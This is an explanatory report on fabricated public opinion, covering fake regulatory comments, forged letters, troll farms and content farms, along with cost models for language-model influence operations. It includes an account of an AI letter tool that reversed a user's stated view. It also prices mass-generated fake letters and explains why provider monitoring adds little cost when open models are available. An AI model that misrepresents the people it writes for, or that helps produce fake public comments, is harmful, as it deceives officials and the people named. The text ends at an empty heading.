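# Machine-generated text and the fabrication of public opinion through fake accounts and letters

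## What it means to fabricate public opinion

Fabricating public opinion means sending officials, editors or other readers messages that falsely appear to come from members of the public. The messages may be letters to a legislator, comments on a proposed regulation, letters to a newspaper or posts on social media. The sender may invent the people who supposedly wrote them or use real people's names without permission. Campaigners and governments first did this with human writers, but programs that produce fluent text can now write the messages.

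In spring 2026 the US Department of Labor invited comments on a proposed rule that would help 401(k) plans, the common American workplace retirement accounts, invest in private equity and similar assets. It received more than 47,000. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. DOL's 401(k) Rule Analysis of Public Comments* (2026) counted about 43,000 form letters among them, some 12,000 for the rule and 31,000 against. Officials had to decide what these letters showed about the public.

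Sifting through some 40,000 public comments typically takes months, according to Axios' *Trump rule for private equity in 401(k)s gets 40k comments* (2026), and whether they show support for the rule depends on which comments one counts. The form letters were heavily against it. Among the 222 comments of 500 words or more, Gibson Dunn, a law firm that favours the rule, counted 121 in support and 101 opposed.

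In August, Bloomberg reported that some of the people named on the 12,000 supportive letters were dead. Its reporters tried to reach dozens of those named and found five cases in which the person or a relative denied sending a letter, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). The letters followed five templates and arrived in nearly equal daily numbers from 29 April to 5 May, then stopped, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* (2026). They also lacked the city, state or email address that nearly all the opposing comments included.

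Five denials do not prove that all 12,000 letters were fake. The even daily numbers suggest a single sender working in batches, but they don't show where that sender got the names. Bloomberg asked more than two dozen investment firms, trade groups and advocacy organisations who was behind the letters, and none said they knew. The letters could also have been written without a language model, since anyone can copy five templates.

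### The terms

Astroturfing means presenting a campaign organised or paid for by a hidden sponsor as spontaneous support from ordinary people. In *Inauthentic Authenticity*, Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026) trace the word to the US senator Lloyd Bentsen. In 1985, after receiving a flood of letters against his plan to raise taxes on alcohol, he reportedly said that a Texan can tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of synthetic grass. They are not sure the story is accurate. They also ask whether the alcohol lobby wrote and mailed the letters, paid others to do it, or drafted them for citizens to sign. The word "astroturfing" covers all three, although the last is very different from the first two.

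A sockpuppet is an account that poses as an independent person but is run by someone who also controls other accounts or is hiding their identity. *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (Keller, Schoch and colleagues, 2019) studies a Twitter campaign by South Korea's intelligence service whose participants pretended to be ordinary citizens acting independently. A persona is the invented name, biography, views and writing style behind a sockpuppet or a letter. These details sometimes contradict each other. One email to a US state legislator presented its sender, "Rebecca Johnson", as a single father, in a test that the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

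A troll farm is an organisation that pays people to post under false identities. The best-known example is the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg, whose employees posed as Americans on social media before the 2016 presidential election. A content farm is a website or group of websites that publishes large amounts of cheap text for advertising income or influence. News-USA Today appears to be one. Within two months it quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, as the foundation's Josh Richman wrote on Techdirt in June 2026.

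A mass comment campaign is a drive that produces many similar submissions to a public body, such as the 31,000 form letters against the 401(k) rule. It is legitimate when the people whose names appear agreed to take part. A language model is a program trained on text that writes new text in reply to an instruction. It repeatedly estimates how probable each possible next word is and chooses one. ChatGPT is the most familiar product built on a language model.

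### Three questions and four letters

People arguing about fake comments tend to treat three separate questions as one: who or what wrote the text, whether the named person exists and consented to the message, and whether that person holds the opinion it expresses.

The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021) has separate categories for comments that software generates and comments that carry the name of someone who did not submit them, which it calls "malattributed". These categories cover authorship and identity but not belief, which an agency has no obvious way to check.

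Four letters show how the answers can vary independently.

| The letter | Who or what wrote it? | Does the named person exist, and did they consent? | Does that person hold the opinion? | Fabricated comment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A form letter that someone willingly signs | Campaign staff | Yes | Probably | No |
| An AI-assisted letter, which a language model drafts and the signer approves | A language model | Yes | Probably | No |
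| A human-written letter in a stolen name | A person other than the signer | Exists, did not consent | Unknown | Yes |
| A machine-written letter from an invented person | A language model | Does not exist | There is nobody to hold it | Yes |

A fabricated comment is a submission in the name of a person who does not exist or did not consent to it, so only the last two letters qualify. The signer of a form letter may not have chosen any of its words, but Bloomberg, as quoted by Raw Story, calls such letters neither unusual nor improper as long as the people named really signed them. A letter written by a language model seems no worse. Someone who writes poorly, reads the model's draft, agrees with it and signs it has done at least as much as someone who signs a template.

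Identity misuse means putting a real person's stolen name or address on a message without that person's consent. It needs no new technology. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal and the firm Mercury Analytics surveyed 345 people whose names were on comments about an earlier Labor Department rule on the duties of financial advisers. Fifty replied, and 20 of those denied having posted the comment, according to InvestmentNews' *Fake comments hit regulators seeking input on proposed rules* (2017). Only about one person in seven answered, so the 40% rate can't be generalized to the other comments, but 20 denials are enough to show that the practice existed. It happened on a far larger scale in the 2017 comments on net neutrality, of which New York's attorney general found 9.3 million under false identities.

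Identity is also the question outsiders can most often settle. Danna Oderman died in December 2025, and a comment in her name reached the Labor Department the following May. Her son told Bloomberg it was not hers, and a nationwide search of public records found no one else with that name, which rules out a namesake as the author. It is harder to establish what someone believes. Karl Giberson, a retired professor whose name was also on a supportive letter, told Bloomberg that it did not reflect his views at all. The letter would still have been a fabricated comment if he had agreed with it.

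Even an error-free AI-text detector, a program that estimates whether a language model wrote a text, could not reliably identify fabricated opinion. It would flag a real person's harmless AI-assisted letter along with an AI-written letter from an invented person, and it would miss a human-written letter sent under a stolen name.

A letter can also carry a real person's name but misstate what that person believes. The Contrarian's *I Typed ‘Block the Merger.’ AI Revised it to ‘Drop Your Opposition.’* is a first-person account by an archival producer who opposes Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery. In August 2026 she visited the website of Neighbors for Strong Communities, which offered to help Californians write to their attorney general, Rob Bonta, about his lawsuit to block the deal. She typed 14 words thanking him for the lawsuit. The resulting draft had her name, email address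 and ZIP code at the bottom, but it included a memory of unemployment she had never described and ended by pleading with Bonta to drop his opposition.

The site lets people review a draft before sending it. Tanner Kelly, who co-founded the group and whose company supplies the software, calls the letters AI-assisted. If the visitor had pressed Send without reading the draft, the letter would have come from a real person but stated the opposite of her opinion. Whether that counts as fabrication depends on whether clicking Send without reading amounts to consent to the text, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The account describes one visit by a declared opponent of the merger, so it cannot show how often the tool produces a letter that contradicts the writer's view.

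Who paid for a campaign is a separate question. Alloing and colleagues use "authenticity" for the nature of the citizens involved and "sincerity" for how open the sponsoring organisation is about its role. A company that secretly funds a letter drive among people who agree with it is astroturfing, even though every letter may be genuine. Kelly says his campaign is independent of Paramount but declined to say who funds it.

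### Why messages count as evidence

To write a letter, someone has to know that an issue exists, find out whom to address, and spend time putting an argument together. People who barely care will not bother, so whoever receives the letter can infer that the writer cares. Kreps and Kriner note that politicians have long read their mail this way, especially when several constituents make the same points independently. Letters are evidence of how strongly the writers feel, but they were never a good guide to how many people agree, because letter writers are not a random sample, and polls measure agreement better.

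Theories of lobbying apply the same idea to the number of letters, holding that legislators should respond to a large volume of messages because it is costly to produce. In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness* (2017), John Cluverius argues that technology and new campaign methods have flattened that cost. According to a summary of his results in the Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’*, the volume of messages had no effect on how legislators responded, and more messages might even be counterproductive.

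The Congressional Management Foundation, which works with congressional offices, similarly reports in *Advocacy organizations are focusing on ease and efficiency when lobbying Congress* that form emails seldom change the minds of members of Congress and that personal contact does more. When the foundation showed such findings to one association's grassroots director, the director replied that the boss likes to see numbers.

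At least some officials were discounting identical letters well before language models could write good ones. Individually worded letters remained credible for longer because each had presumably taken somebody some effort. That presumption no longer holds, since a language model can produce thousands of differently worded letters with almost no work.

### The channels and what they check

Legislators' mail is the oldest of the four main channels. For *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus*, Henderson, Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues interviewed and surveyed congressional staff. They found that offices record incoming correspondence but also seek out opinions, so mail is only one influence on how an office sees its district. Offices mainly want to know whether a writer lives in the district, and the usual evidence is an address. Kreps and Kriner sensibly advise staff to be wary of messages with no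 specifics about the district or state, although anyone could find such details on a map.

Regulators' comment periods are more open. A US agency that wants to make a rule generally has to publish a draft, invite comments from "interested persons" and consider what they send. Agencies do little to check commenters' identities. Some 12,000 comments in the Labor Department's file on the 401(k) rule gave a name but no city, state or email address. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2019 that agencies lacked processes and policies for identifying and handling comments submitted under false names.

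Many regulators would reply that this matters less than it seems, because they do not tally comments. The public tends to treat a comment period as a vote, while regulators value comments only for technical information, according to the description of *Public Input in Agency Rulemaking*, a Federalist Society panel discussion. Axios likewise expected the comments on the 401(k) rule to affect how the department carries it out, but not to decide whether it goes ahead.

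*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022), by the team that wrote the Administrative Conference report, took a similar view. The team concluded that such comments were not a crisis for regulators at that time, and knew of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. It interviewed agency staff in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and did not seek a representative sample.

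Newspaper letters pages are probably the strictest of the four. They commonly ask for a full name, an address and a telephone number, and some editors call or email to confirm that the person sent the letter. This is practical because they print only a few letters. A call can reveal that a name was stolen if the contact details belong to the real person. It works less well when the sender has invented a person and answers the phone under that name.

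Social media sites usually ask for little more than a working email address or phone number, and many let people post under any name they like. Alloing and colleagues list anonymity, cheap access and fast circulation among the features that encourage astroturfing on these sites. Platforms have policies on authenticity, but a site that welcomes pseudonyms cannot treat a made-up name as proof of deceit. Readers seldom have anything but the profile to judge by, and the persona's creator controls that.

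### False opinions and false facts

A fabricated letter can consist entirely of true statements. Alloing and colleagues criticise the use of "astroturfing" and "disinformation" as synonyms and point out that astroturf messages sometimes support verified information. Conversely, a constituent who writes a sincere letter full of mistakes still gives her representative accurate evidence of what she thinks.

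The comment in Danna Oderman's name predicted that opening 401(k) plans to private markets would bring more capital to American businesses and lift the economy. That prediction is open to debate. The Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, a government body, made a similar one under its own name, writing that wider access could help small businesses raise capital. A fact-checker could go through the Oderman comment line by line and miss the falsehood, because it is in the signature, which attributes the prediction to a woman who had died five months earlier.

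The damage from that depends on what the reader uses the letters for. An official who reads comments only for their arguments loses little but time, because the forecast is no better or worse than it was before. Anyone who cites the 12,000 letters as a measure of support is relying on the names, which Bloomberg found to be false in all five cases.

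## Investigations of letter mills, paid trolls and content farms before language models

People were fabricating millions of public comments before language models could write a passable letter. The biggest American case on record concerns net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, barred providers from blocking or slowing websites and from charging for faster delivery. In 2017 its next chairman, Ajit Pai, moved to repeal those rules and invited public comments, and more than 22 million arrived. The commission voted three to two for repeal that December.

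New York's attorney general opened an investigation, and in May 2021 Letitia James, who by then held the office, announced that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Her office traced 8.5 million to a campaign funded by the broadband industry and 7.7 million to a 19-year-old in California who wanted to keep the rules, as Arbel reported in *New York Attorney General* (2021). It could not identify who sent another 1.6 million, which also favoured the rules and often gave addresses outside the United States. In total, 9.3 million fake comments supported net neutrality, slightly more than the number that opposed it.

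### What the industry paid for

Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on its campaign. According to internal documents, it wanted to give Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. As far as James's office could establish, the group thought it was buying real comments. According to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021), the work went to six lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details and sell them to marketers.

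The lead generators were supposed to recruit most people through "co-registration". Somebody signing up for a reward would see the offer alongside an invitation to oppose net neutrality, and the firm would file a comment for anyone who accepted the invitation. The rewards ranged from discounted children's films to free trials of male enhancement products, according to Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments*.

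Nearly every firm, without asking the people involved, took names and addresses it had bought or collected months or years earlier for other purposes and passed them off as new recruits, according to the passages of James's report that New Statesman (2021) quotes. One small advertising firm, LCX, claimed that its ads had persuaded 1.5 million people. It had copied about 1.4 million of the names from a stolen database that someone had posted online, and most of the rest from a list it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier, according to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*.

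The sponsor paid $4.2 million for 8.5 million comments, or about 49 cents each. If that money also paid for the half a million fake letters the campaign sent to Congress, the price was about 47 cents per message. The sponsor supposedly believed it was paying for real consent. Copying a row out of an old database costs almost nothing, so most of the money was presumably profit for somebody along the chain.

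Broadband for America hired a political consultancy, which hired another company, which hired LCX. James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm had direct knowledge of the fraud, and therefore did not find that they had broken New York law. But it found that the campaign's organisers ignored warning signs and hid the industry's role. A sponsor who buys signatures through two intermediaries cannot easily tell that they are fake and has little reason to check.

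Only the lead generators paid penalties. James settled with three of them in 2021 and three more in 2023. The table combines the 2021 amounts from Law & Crime with the 2023 amounts from Insurance Journal (2023), including smaller sums that went to San Diego's district attorney and to Colorado.

| Firm | Fake comments on net neutrality | Payment | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | about 4.8 million | $3.7 million | 2021 |
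| Opt-Intelligence | more than 250,000 | $550,000 | 2021 |
| React2Media | about 329,000 | $150,000 | 2021 |
| LCX | 1.5 million | $500,000 | 2023 |
| Lead ID | 1.5 million | $30,000 | 2023 |
| Ifficient (as an intermediary) | more than 840,000 | $85,000 | 2023 |

The settlements total just over $5 million, more than the campaign had cost, but the amounts varied widely, from about 77 cents per fake comment for Fluent to 2 cents for Lead ID. Several of the firms had also faked messages for other clients. According to Insurance Journal, lead generators from the broadband campaign produced more than a million fake comments in other rulemakings and 3.5 million fake signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and officials.

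The Californian student acted without a sponsor. His comments used names and addresses made up by software rather than stolen from real people, according to the passage of the attorney general's report that HuffPost quotes. This made the comments harder to catch by the most obvious method, asking the people named.

Two surveys tried that method in 2017, and Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said They Support Ajit Pai's Plan… Were Fake* (2017) describes both. The Wall Street Journal surveyed 2,757 supposed commenters, and 72% said they had not posted the comments. Startup Policy Lab wrote to a random sample of 450,000. Among those who replied, 88% of the people named on comments for repeal denied sending them, compared with 4% of those named on comments for keeping the rules. The surveys would have missed the student's 7.7 million comments because invented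 people cannot answer a survey, so someone reading the results in 2017 would have wrongly concluded that only one side had cheated.

### Templates and how analysts found them

Many of the fake comments were word-for-word copies, which anyone could find with a text search. One batch was harder to detect because its wording varied. A commenter wrote, "I strongly urge you to undo President Obama's decision to take over broadband." Another wrote, "I want to urge the commissioners to overturn Obama's order to control the Internet." A search for either sentence might find only one comment, so each could pass for one person's own writing.

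Both comments came from a search-and-replace template. The template is a fixed text with slots, and each slot has a list of phrases that mean roughly the same thing. A program fills each slot with one phrase from its list. Quartz reconstructed the template and found around 20 slots. With only three choices per slot, it could produce 3 to the 20th power, or about 3.5 billion, different comments. Jeff Kao, the data scientist who discovered the batch, told Quartz he could probably write a program to compose and submit such comments in about an hour.

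Kao published his analysis on HackerNoon (2017). He first merged exact duplicates, which cut the 22 million comments to just under 3 million distinct texts. He then used existing tables that assign every common English word a list of numbers, called a vector. Words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors. Kao averaged the vectors of all the words in each comment. Replacing "overturn" with "undo" hardly changes this average, so comments from one template end up close together. Using a clustering program, which groups nearby vectors, Kao found nearly 150 groups.

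The largest group in favour of repeal held 1.3 million comments. Other groups were full of repeated sentences, but in this one every comment was different, though all made the same points in the same order and in the same stilted tone. When Kao lined the comments up, he could see the slots where one phrase had been swapped for another.

The few repeats in the batch also fit random generation by a program. A program that draws 1.3 million comments at random from 3.5 billion possibilities should produce the same comment twice about 240 times, and almost certainly never three times. Kao noted that some comments appeared twice and none more often. This is only a consistency check, because the number of possibilities is a rough estimate, but it is hard to think of a group of human writers who would produce that pattern.

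A template shows that the texts have a common source, but not that the people named on them never agreed, because an honest campaign could also give each willing signer a slightly different version. (Kao found a similar template behind about 100,000 comments for keeping the rules.) To find out whether the people named had consented, someone had to look at the names.

In 2019, BuzzFeed News' *The New Way To Hack Democracy* traced the 1.3 million comments Kao had identified to Media Bridge, a Virginia consultancy that had enlisted LCX to find the commenters. The FCC had let campaigns upload comments in bulk, and its records showed that these were part of a batch of 1.9 million from Media Bridge. The reporters also checked large samples of the email addresses against a public index of data breaches. Of the addresses sampled from this batch, 94% belonged to victims of a single breach, at Modern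 Business Solutions.

Media Bridge replied that most Americans appear in some breached database, so a high match rate is a sign of real people. But the reporters had compared how often different uploaders' entries matched this particular breach, and no other major uploader had a match rate above half. Media Bridge's entries also reproduced oddities in the breached data, including a street address with underscores instead of spaces and a Luke Skywalker of Marietta, Georgia.

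Almost all of the other 6% was recycled. About 100,000 people had supposedly commented in 2016 on a rule about cable boxes, and 99.9% of their names and addresses appeared again a year later on comments about net neutrality. No recruiter could find that many people again and get nearly all of them to sign. James's office reached the same conclusion in 2021, and its figures for LCX closely match the reporters'.

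To estimate what the public had really said, Kao removed duplicates and clusters, which left fewer than 800,000 comments. He read a random sample of 1,000 and found three clearly in favour of repeal, which implies that about 99.7% of the remaining commenters wanted to keep the rules or at least did not ask for repeal. Stanford CIS's *Filtering Out the Bots* (2018) used the same 800,000 comments and also found overwhelming support for the rules.

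These figures are good evidence about people who cared enough to write their own comment, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because the filter discards honest form letters along with fraudulent ones. Ryan Singel, who wrote the Stanford analysis, acknowledged that many people had knowingly submitted letters that interest groups had drafted, according to Education Week (2018).

### The letters Bonner and Associates forged

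A much smaller fraud in 2009 cost far more per letter. The House of Representatives was about to vote on the Waxman-Markey climate bill, and a coal industry group, the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, wanted changes to it. The coalition's consultant, the Hawthorn Group, hired a Washington firm, Bonner and Associates, to collect five letters from local organisations in each of seven Democrats' districts.

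Bonner had seven permanent employees overseeing dozens of temporary ones, according to Mother Jones' *Inside Bonner’s Climate Letter Forgeries* (2009). Five temps worked on the coal contract. They called groups such as pensioners and veterans, using scripts that never mentioned the coal industry, and offered them a letter that Bonner had already drafted. The firm paid a bonus of $100 for the first two letters and $50 for any more.

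One temporary employee forged a letter on his first day. He lasted seven and a half days, forged 13 letters by Bonner's account, and earned $350 in bonuses. A permanent employee was supposed to verify every letter, but she was on emergency medical leave, and some letters went to Congress before her substitute had properly reviewed them.

Counts of the forgeries differ slightly. In *Testimony of Steve Miller*, the coalition's president, Miller (2009), said that Bonner sent 58 letters and admitted that 12 were false. The coalition's lawyers verified 44 of the other 46 and had doubts about two. Roll Call (2009) put the number of forgeries at 14 or more. On any of these counts, about three-quarters of the letters came from real organisations that had agreed to send them, although Mother Jones asked how well those organisations understood what they were signing.

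Bonner billed Hawthorn $43,500, or $750 per letter, but was never paid. That rate was about 1,500 times the price of a comment to the FCC. Each letter was meant to come from an organisation the legislator knew. Representative Tom Perriello of Virginia received five in the name of the Charlottesville branch of the NAACP, the country's oldest civil rights organisation, on what looked like its letterhead.

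Bonner found the forgeries three or four days before the vote and told Hawthorn, but nobody told the legislators until afterwards. Perriello told a hearing, published as the House Select Committee on Energy Independence and Global Warming's *Fraudulent Letters Opposing Clean Energy Legislation* (2010), that a local Hispanic organisation had contacted his office after hearing from Bonner that its name was on a fake letter. His staff then noticed similar wording in other letters, which led them to the five forged in the NAACP's name.

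James Sensenbrenner, the committee's senior Republican, stressed that the forger was one temp whom Bonner had fired, while Edward Markey, the chairman, blamed a systematic lack of oversight. Markey had the better case, since a firm that pays by the letter and has one person checking the letters should expect some forgeries. But nothing in the testimony shows that Bonner's managers wanted forgeries, and the same is true of the broadband companies eight years later.

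### Paid posters in Russia and China

Governments have hired people directly to fabricate public opinion. The Internet Research Agency, a troll farm in St Petersburg, was organised like a large office. According to the US Justice Department's February 2018 indictment, it employed hundreds of people, and by July 2016 more than 80 of them worked on the project aimed at the United States. By September 2016, the budget of the wider operation, which also covered Russia and other countries, exceeded $1.25 million a month.

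*The Agency*, Adrian Chen's 2015 article in the New York Times Magazine, describes the work of one former employee, Ludmila Savchuk. She worked two 12-hour shifts in a row and then had two days off. Over each pair of shifts she had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts. The non-political posts made her personas look like real people. She earned 41,000 roubles a month, then about $777, so each item cost the agency roughly 50 to 60 cents in wages. That is close to what Broadband for America paid per comment, though the Russian figure was for newly written text and excluded rent and managers' pay.

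Savchuk had taken the job to expose the agency. She passed documents to Russian journalists and later sued the agency over its labour practices. Western reporters had also been reading leaked internal emails since 2014. The agency kept operating, and American platforms removed its accounts in large numbers only in 2017, after the presidential election. Exposure in Russia evidently did little to keep the posts from reaching readers abroad, whatever effect they had on those readers' attitudes.

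The Chinese government's operation is much bigger and works differently. Chinese internet users call its writers the "50c party", after a rumour that they earn 50 Chinese cents (about eight US cents) per post. Journalists and most academics assumed that these writers argued with the government's critics. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) checked this assumption using two years of emails that an anonymous blogger had released in December 2014. The emails came from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of some 470,000 people in south-eastern China.

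The archive held 2,341 emails, many of them from workers claiming credit for posts they had completed. King and his co-authors extracted 43,757 posts known to be fabricated. Hardly any of the posts argued with anyone. Most were what King and his co-authors call cheerleading, such as patriotic sentiments, inspirational slogans and praise for revolutionary heroes. The posts came in coordinated bursts. King and his co-authors infer that the aim is to change the subject when a discussion might lead people to gather and act together, since arguing would keep that discussion going. They also found the rumour about 50 cents to be wrong, so there is no price per post to compare with the American one.

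They extrapolated their best-known figure, 448 million fabricated posts a year, from this one district to the whole country. They did this in stages and tested their method by surveying people it had identified as government posters. The figure could still be far off if Zhanggong is unusual. The finding about content is more reliable because it comes from posts whose origin is known from the emails.

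The same study shows that readers were bad at identifying 50c party posts. Of 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to the 50c party, about 65% taunted foreign countries or argued about politics, and 5% were cheerleading. Users were accusing people who argued with them, including a comedian and a lawyer, and overlooking the bland posts that officials had written. Many of the officials' posts may have expressed what the officials believed, but they were deceptive because they hid who had ordered them.

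### Content farms

The best-known commercial content farm was Demand Media, an American company that owned the how-to site eHow. Daniel Roth described its method in Wired in 2009. Software generated titles based on what people typed into search engines and how much advertisers would pay to appear beside the answers. Freelancers wrote the articles for about $15 each, and the company's writers and filmmakers together produced about 4,000 articles and videos a day.

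Demand Media operated openly and told investors how it worked, so nobody had to expose it. Its traffic depended on Google, and the business shrank after Google changed its rankings in early 2011 to demote low-quality sites. Its articles weren't presented as public opinion, but they are a useful price comparison. At the bottom of the market, an original page by a human writer cost 30 times what Broadband for America paid for a comment.

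A political example is a network of American local news sites with ties to conservative businesspeople. In December 2019, Priyanjana Bengani of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism identified at least 450 sites in the network by looking for shared servers and tracking codes. A company called Metric Media owned 189 of them, which looked like independent papers from towns in ten states. Over two weeks, the Metric Media sites published more than 15,000 different stories, of which only about a hundred carried a human reporter's byline. Software had filled in most of the others from public data, a method similar to the FCC template. In 2020, the New York Times reported that Republican campaigns and corporate clients had ordered some of the network's stories, and that freelancers earned between $3 and $36 a job.

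### What limited these operations

The cost of original messages depended on the labour needed to produce them. Bonner's callers spent two weeks obtaining fewer than 60 letters, and the Internet Research Agency needed hundreds of paid staff. Campaigns that sent millions of messages repeated a handful of texts, or one text with the synonyms changed, which worked as long as recipients only counted the messages.

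Repetition exposed many of the fakes. Perriello's staff caught the NAACP letters because they sounded like another forgery. The template Kao identified could produce billions of comments, but they all made the same argument. Names were reused too. LCX reused an old list, and in South Carolina in 2018 a legislator received a form email in the name of a close friend he had seen that week, called him and learned that the friend hadn't sent it. Timing could also be too regular. BuzzFeed News found that when LCX supplied more than 17,000 letters to Texas lawmakers, its records showed Texans signing as often at 3 a.m. as at 3 p.m.

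Language skill limited which audiences an employee could write for. Marat Mindiyarov, another former employee of the Internet Research Agency, told the Washington Post in 2018 that he had tried to move to the department that wrote for Americans but failed its English test. The agency wanted English good enough that readers would not suspect a foreign writer, and people in St Petersburg who can write that well can find other work.

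People who worked for these operations could also expose them. Savchuk talked to reporters, and a co-founder of LCX called the firm "completely fraudulent" in a sworn deposition. His testimony came in a lawsuit filed in 2011, years before LCX worked on net neutrality, but the firm's later clients apparently never found it. The Californian student had no employees who could expose him and no writers to pay, but his comments lacked variety. BuzzFeed News counted nearly 8 million copies of a single sentence supporting the net neutrality rules, apparently his, under addresses from a website that generates throwaway email accounts.

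## Cost models and market prices: what automation makes cheaper

Campaigns that fabricate public opinion used to have to choose between sending many messages and sending original ones, because someone had to be paid to write each original message. A language model can produce original messages in large numbers. How much money this saves depends on how much of the budget went to writing and on what else the campaign has to buy.

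### The parts of an operation

An influence operation is a coordinated, deceptive effort to change what a population believes or does. An operation that uses fake members of the public needs six things, and a language model lowers the cost of some much more than others.

| Part | What it involves | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Writing letters, comments or posts | Removes almost the whole cost of writing |
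| Personas | Inventing biographies, views and styles, and keeping them consistent | Makes this much cheaper |
| Accounts or names | Phone numbers for social media accounts, or lists of people for letters | Very little |
| Delivery | Filing comments, sending mail, publishing posts | Little, since simple programs already did this |
| Coordination | Deciding which persona says what, and when | Could replace some managers |
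| Audience | Getting people to read the messages and care about them | Nothing directly |

The price of an identity depends on the channel. Regulators ask commenters for a name, and names are nearly free, as the net neutrality comments showed. A social media account usually requires a phone number that can receive text messages, which a language model cannot supply.

### Two forecasts from 2023

The two main attempts to predict how language models would change these costs date from 2023 and concern models much weaker than the current ones.

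*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) draws on an October 2021 workshop of 30 specialists. Some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. They call their task "inherently speculative" and group the likely changes under three headings that disinformation researchers already used: actors, behaviour and content.

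Under actors, they expected more people to try influence operations as the cost fell, and firms that sell such operations to gain an advantage by automating their writing. Under behaviour, they expected campaigns to grow and existing tactics to become cheaper, such as testing a message on one platform before spreading it to others. They also expected a new tactic, chatbots that argue with people one at a time. Under content, they expected foreign propagandists to make fewer linguistic and cultural mistakes, and copied text to become rarer, which would make campaigns harder to discover.

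Original writing used to be scarce. In one of their examples, Russian military intelligence ran a news site called Inside Syria Media Center under the names of invented journalists. Their articles began to plagiarise one another, and an editor who had received one noticed and started asking questions. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency later hired real freelancers for other sites, but some grew suspicious and looked into who was paying them. A language model would have let the Russians avoid both the plagiarism and the need for freelancers.

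Goldstein and his co-authors also listed what they did not know, including when the public would get easy tools for generating text. ChatGPT, one such tool, had come out less than two months before they published.

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated the savings from using a language model to write posts. From job advertisements and press reports about Russian troll farms, he put wages at $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output at 5 to 25 posts an hour. A human-written post therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91, with an average of 44 cents, while a post written by a language model cost between 0.06 and 2.4 cents.

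Musser did not expect most operators to publish a model's output unread. In his main scenario a person checks each draft, perhaps edits it lightly, and discards the bad ones. The cost of a usable post then depends on five quantities:

- w, the worker's hourly wage
- L, the number of posts the worker can write by hand in an hour
- a, how many times faster the worker can generate and check a draft than write a post
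- c, the computing cost of a draft
- p, the share of drafts that are good enough to use

A post written by hand costs w/L. A usable post from the model costs (w/(aL) + c)/p, because the operator pays to generate and check every draft, including those discarded. If computing is almost free, the model is cheaper whenever a is greater than 1/p. Goldstein and his co-authors had earlier given the same rule with an example: if one draft in five is usable, the model is cheaper as long as a person can read more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

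In the middle of Musser's ranges, a worker earns $5.47 an hour, writes 15 posts an hour, and checks drafts six times faster than writing them. Each draft costs one cent to generate. Suppose three-quarters of the drafts are usable. A post then costs 36 cents by hand and about 9 cents with the model, and 8 of those 9 cents pay the person who checks the drafts.

Since nobody knew the true values, Musser had a program draw 10,000 random combinations from his ranges. On average, the model became worth using once 25% of its drafts were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. A model with 75% usable drafts cut the cost of content by about two-thirds. Over a campaign of 10 million tweets, that saved $3 million, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. Musser estimated from Twitter's data that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each exceeded 10 million tweets by the end of 2021.

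He also asked whether the companies that run language models could raise the cost by monitoring for misuse and closing accounts. He estimated, generously by his own admission, that each closure would cost the campaign's operator about $7 in lost working time. Those losses could add up if every model were monitored, but anyone can download an open model and run it without monitoring. If the best open model produced usable text 90% as often as the monitored one, even ideal monitoring would add less than $250,000 to the cost of the 10-million-tweet campaign.

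The weakest part of the calculation is the value of *a*, the speed of checking text compared with writing it. Musser took his range of 2 to 10 from studies of programmers using AI to write code, and the break-even point depends on *a* more than on anything else. His figures for wages and output come from a handful of reports, nearly all Russian. He also left out the cost of the accounts, and acknowledged that maintaining a large network of them often costs more than the writing.

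### Ten thousand letters at current prices

OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. If each letter is 300 words long, or about 400 tokens, and the operator sends the model 500 tokens of instructions per letter, then 10,000 letters require 5 million tokens of input and 4 million of output.

In September 2026, OpenAI listed its cheapest GPT-6 model, Luna, at 10 cents per million tokens of input and 50 cents per million of output. The letters would cost 50 cents for input and $2 for output, or $2.50 in all. The same job would cost $50 with Sol, the mid-priced model, and $250 with Astra, the most capable of the three. A model that reasons at length before answering uses extra tokens, which could multiply these costs several times. OpenAI has since offered a 40% discount to customers who can wait up to eight hours, which would bring the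 September price for Luna down to $1.50.

Franzen (2026) reports in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* that Luna and Sol are designed for common tasks that need less intelligence, and writing a short letter about a regulation is surely one of those. For 10,000 comments, the output alone would have cost $240 at the GPT-4 price that Musser used in 2023, compared with $4,900 at the broadband industry's 49 cents a comment.

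Checking the letters would now cost far more than generating them. At one minute each, it would take 167 hours and cost about $910 at the middle of Musser's wage range. An operator could save most of that by reading only a sample. This would have been risky in 2023, when models still made mistakes like turning "Rebecca Johnson" into a single father. Current models make fewer such mistakes, so operators producing short letters have less and less need for a human checker, whose pay made up most of Musser's estimate.

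### What a fake account costs

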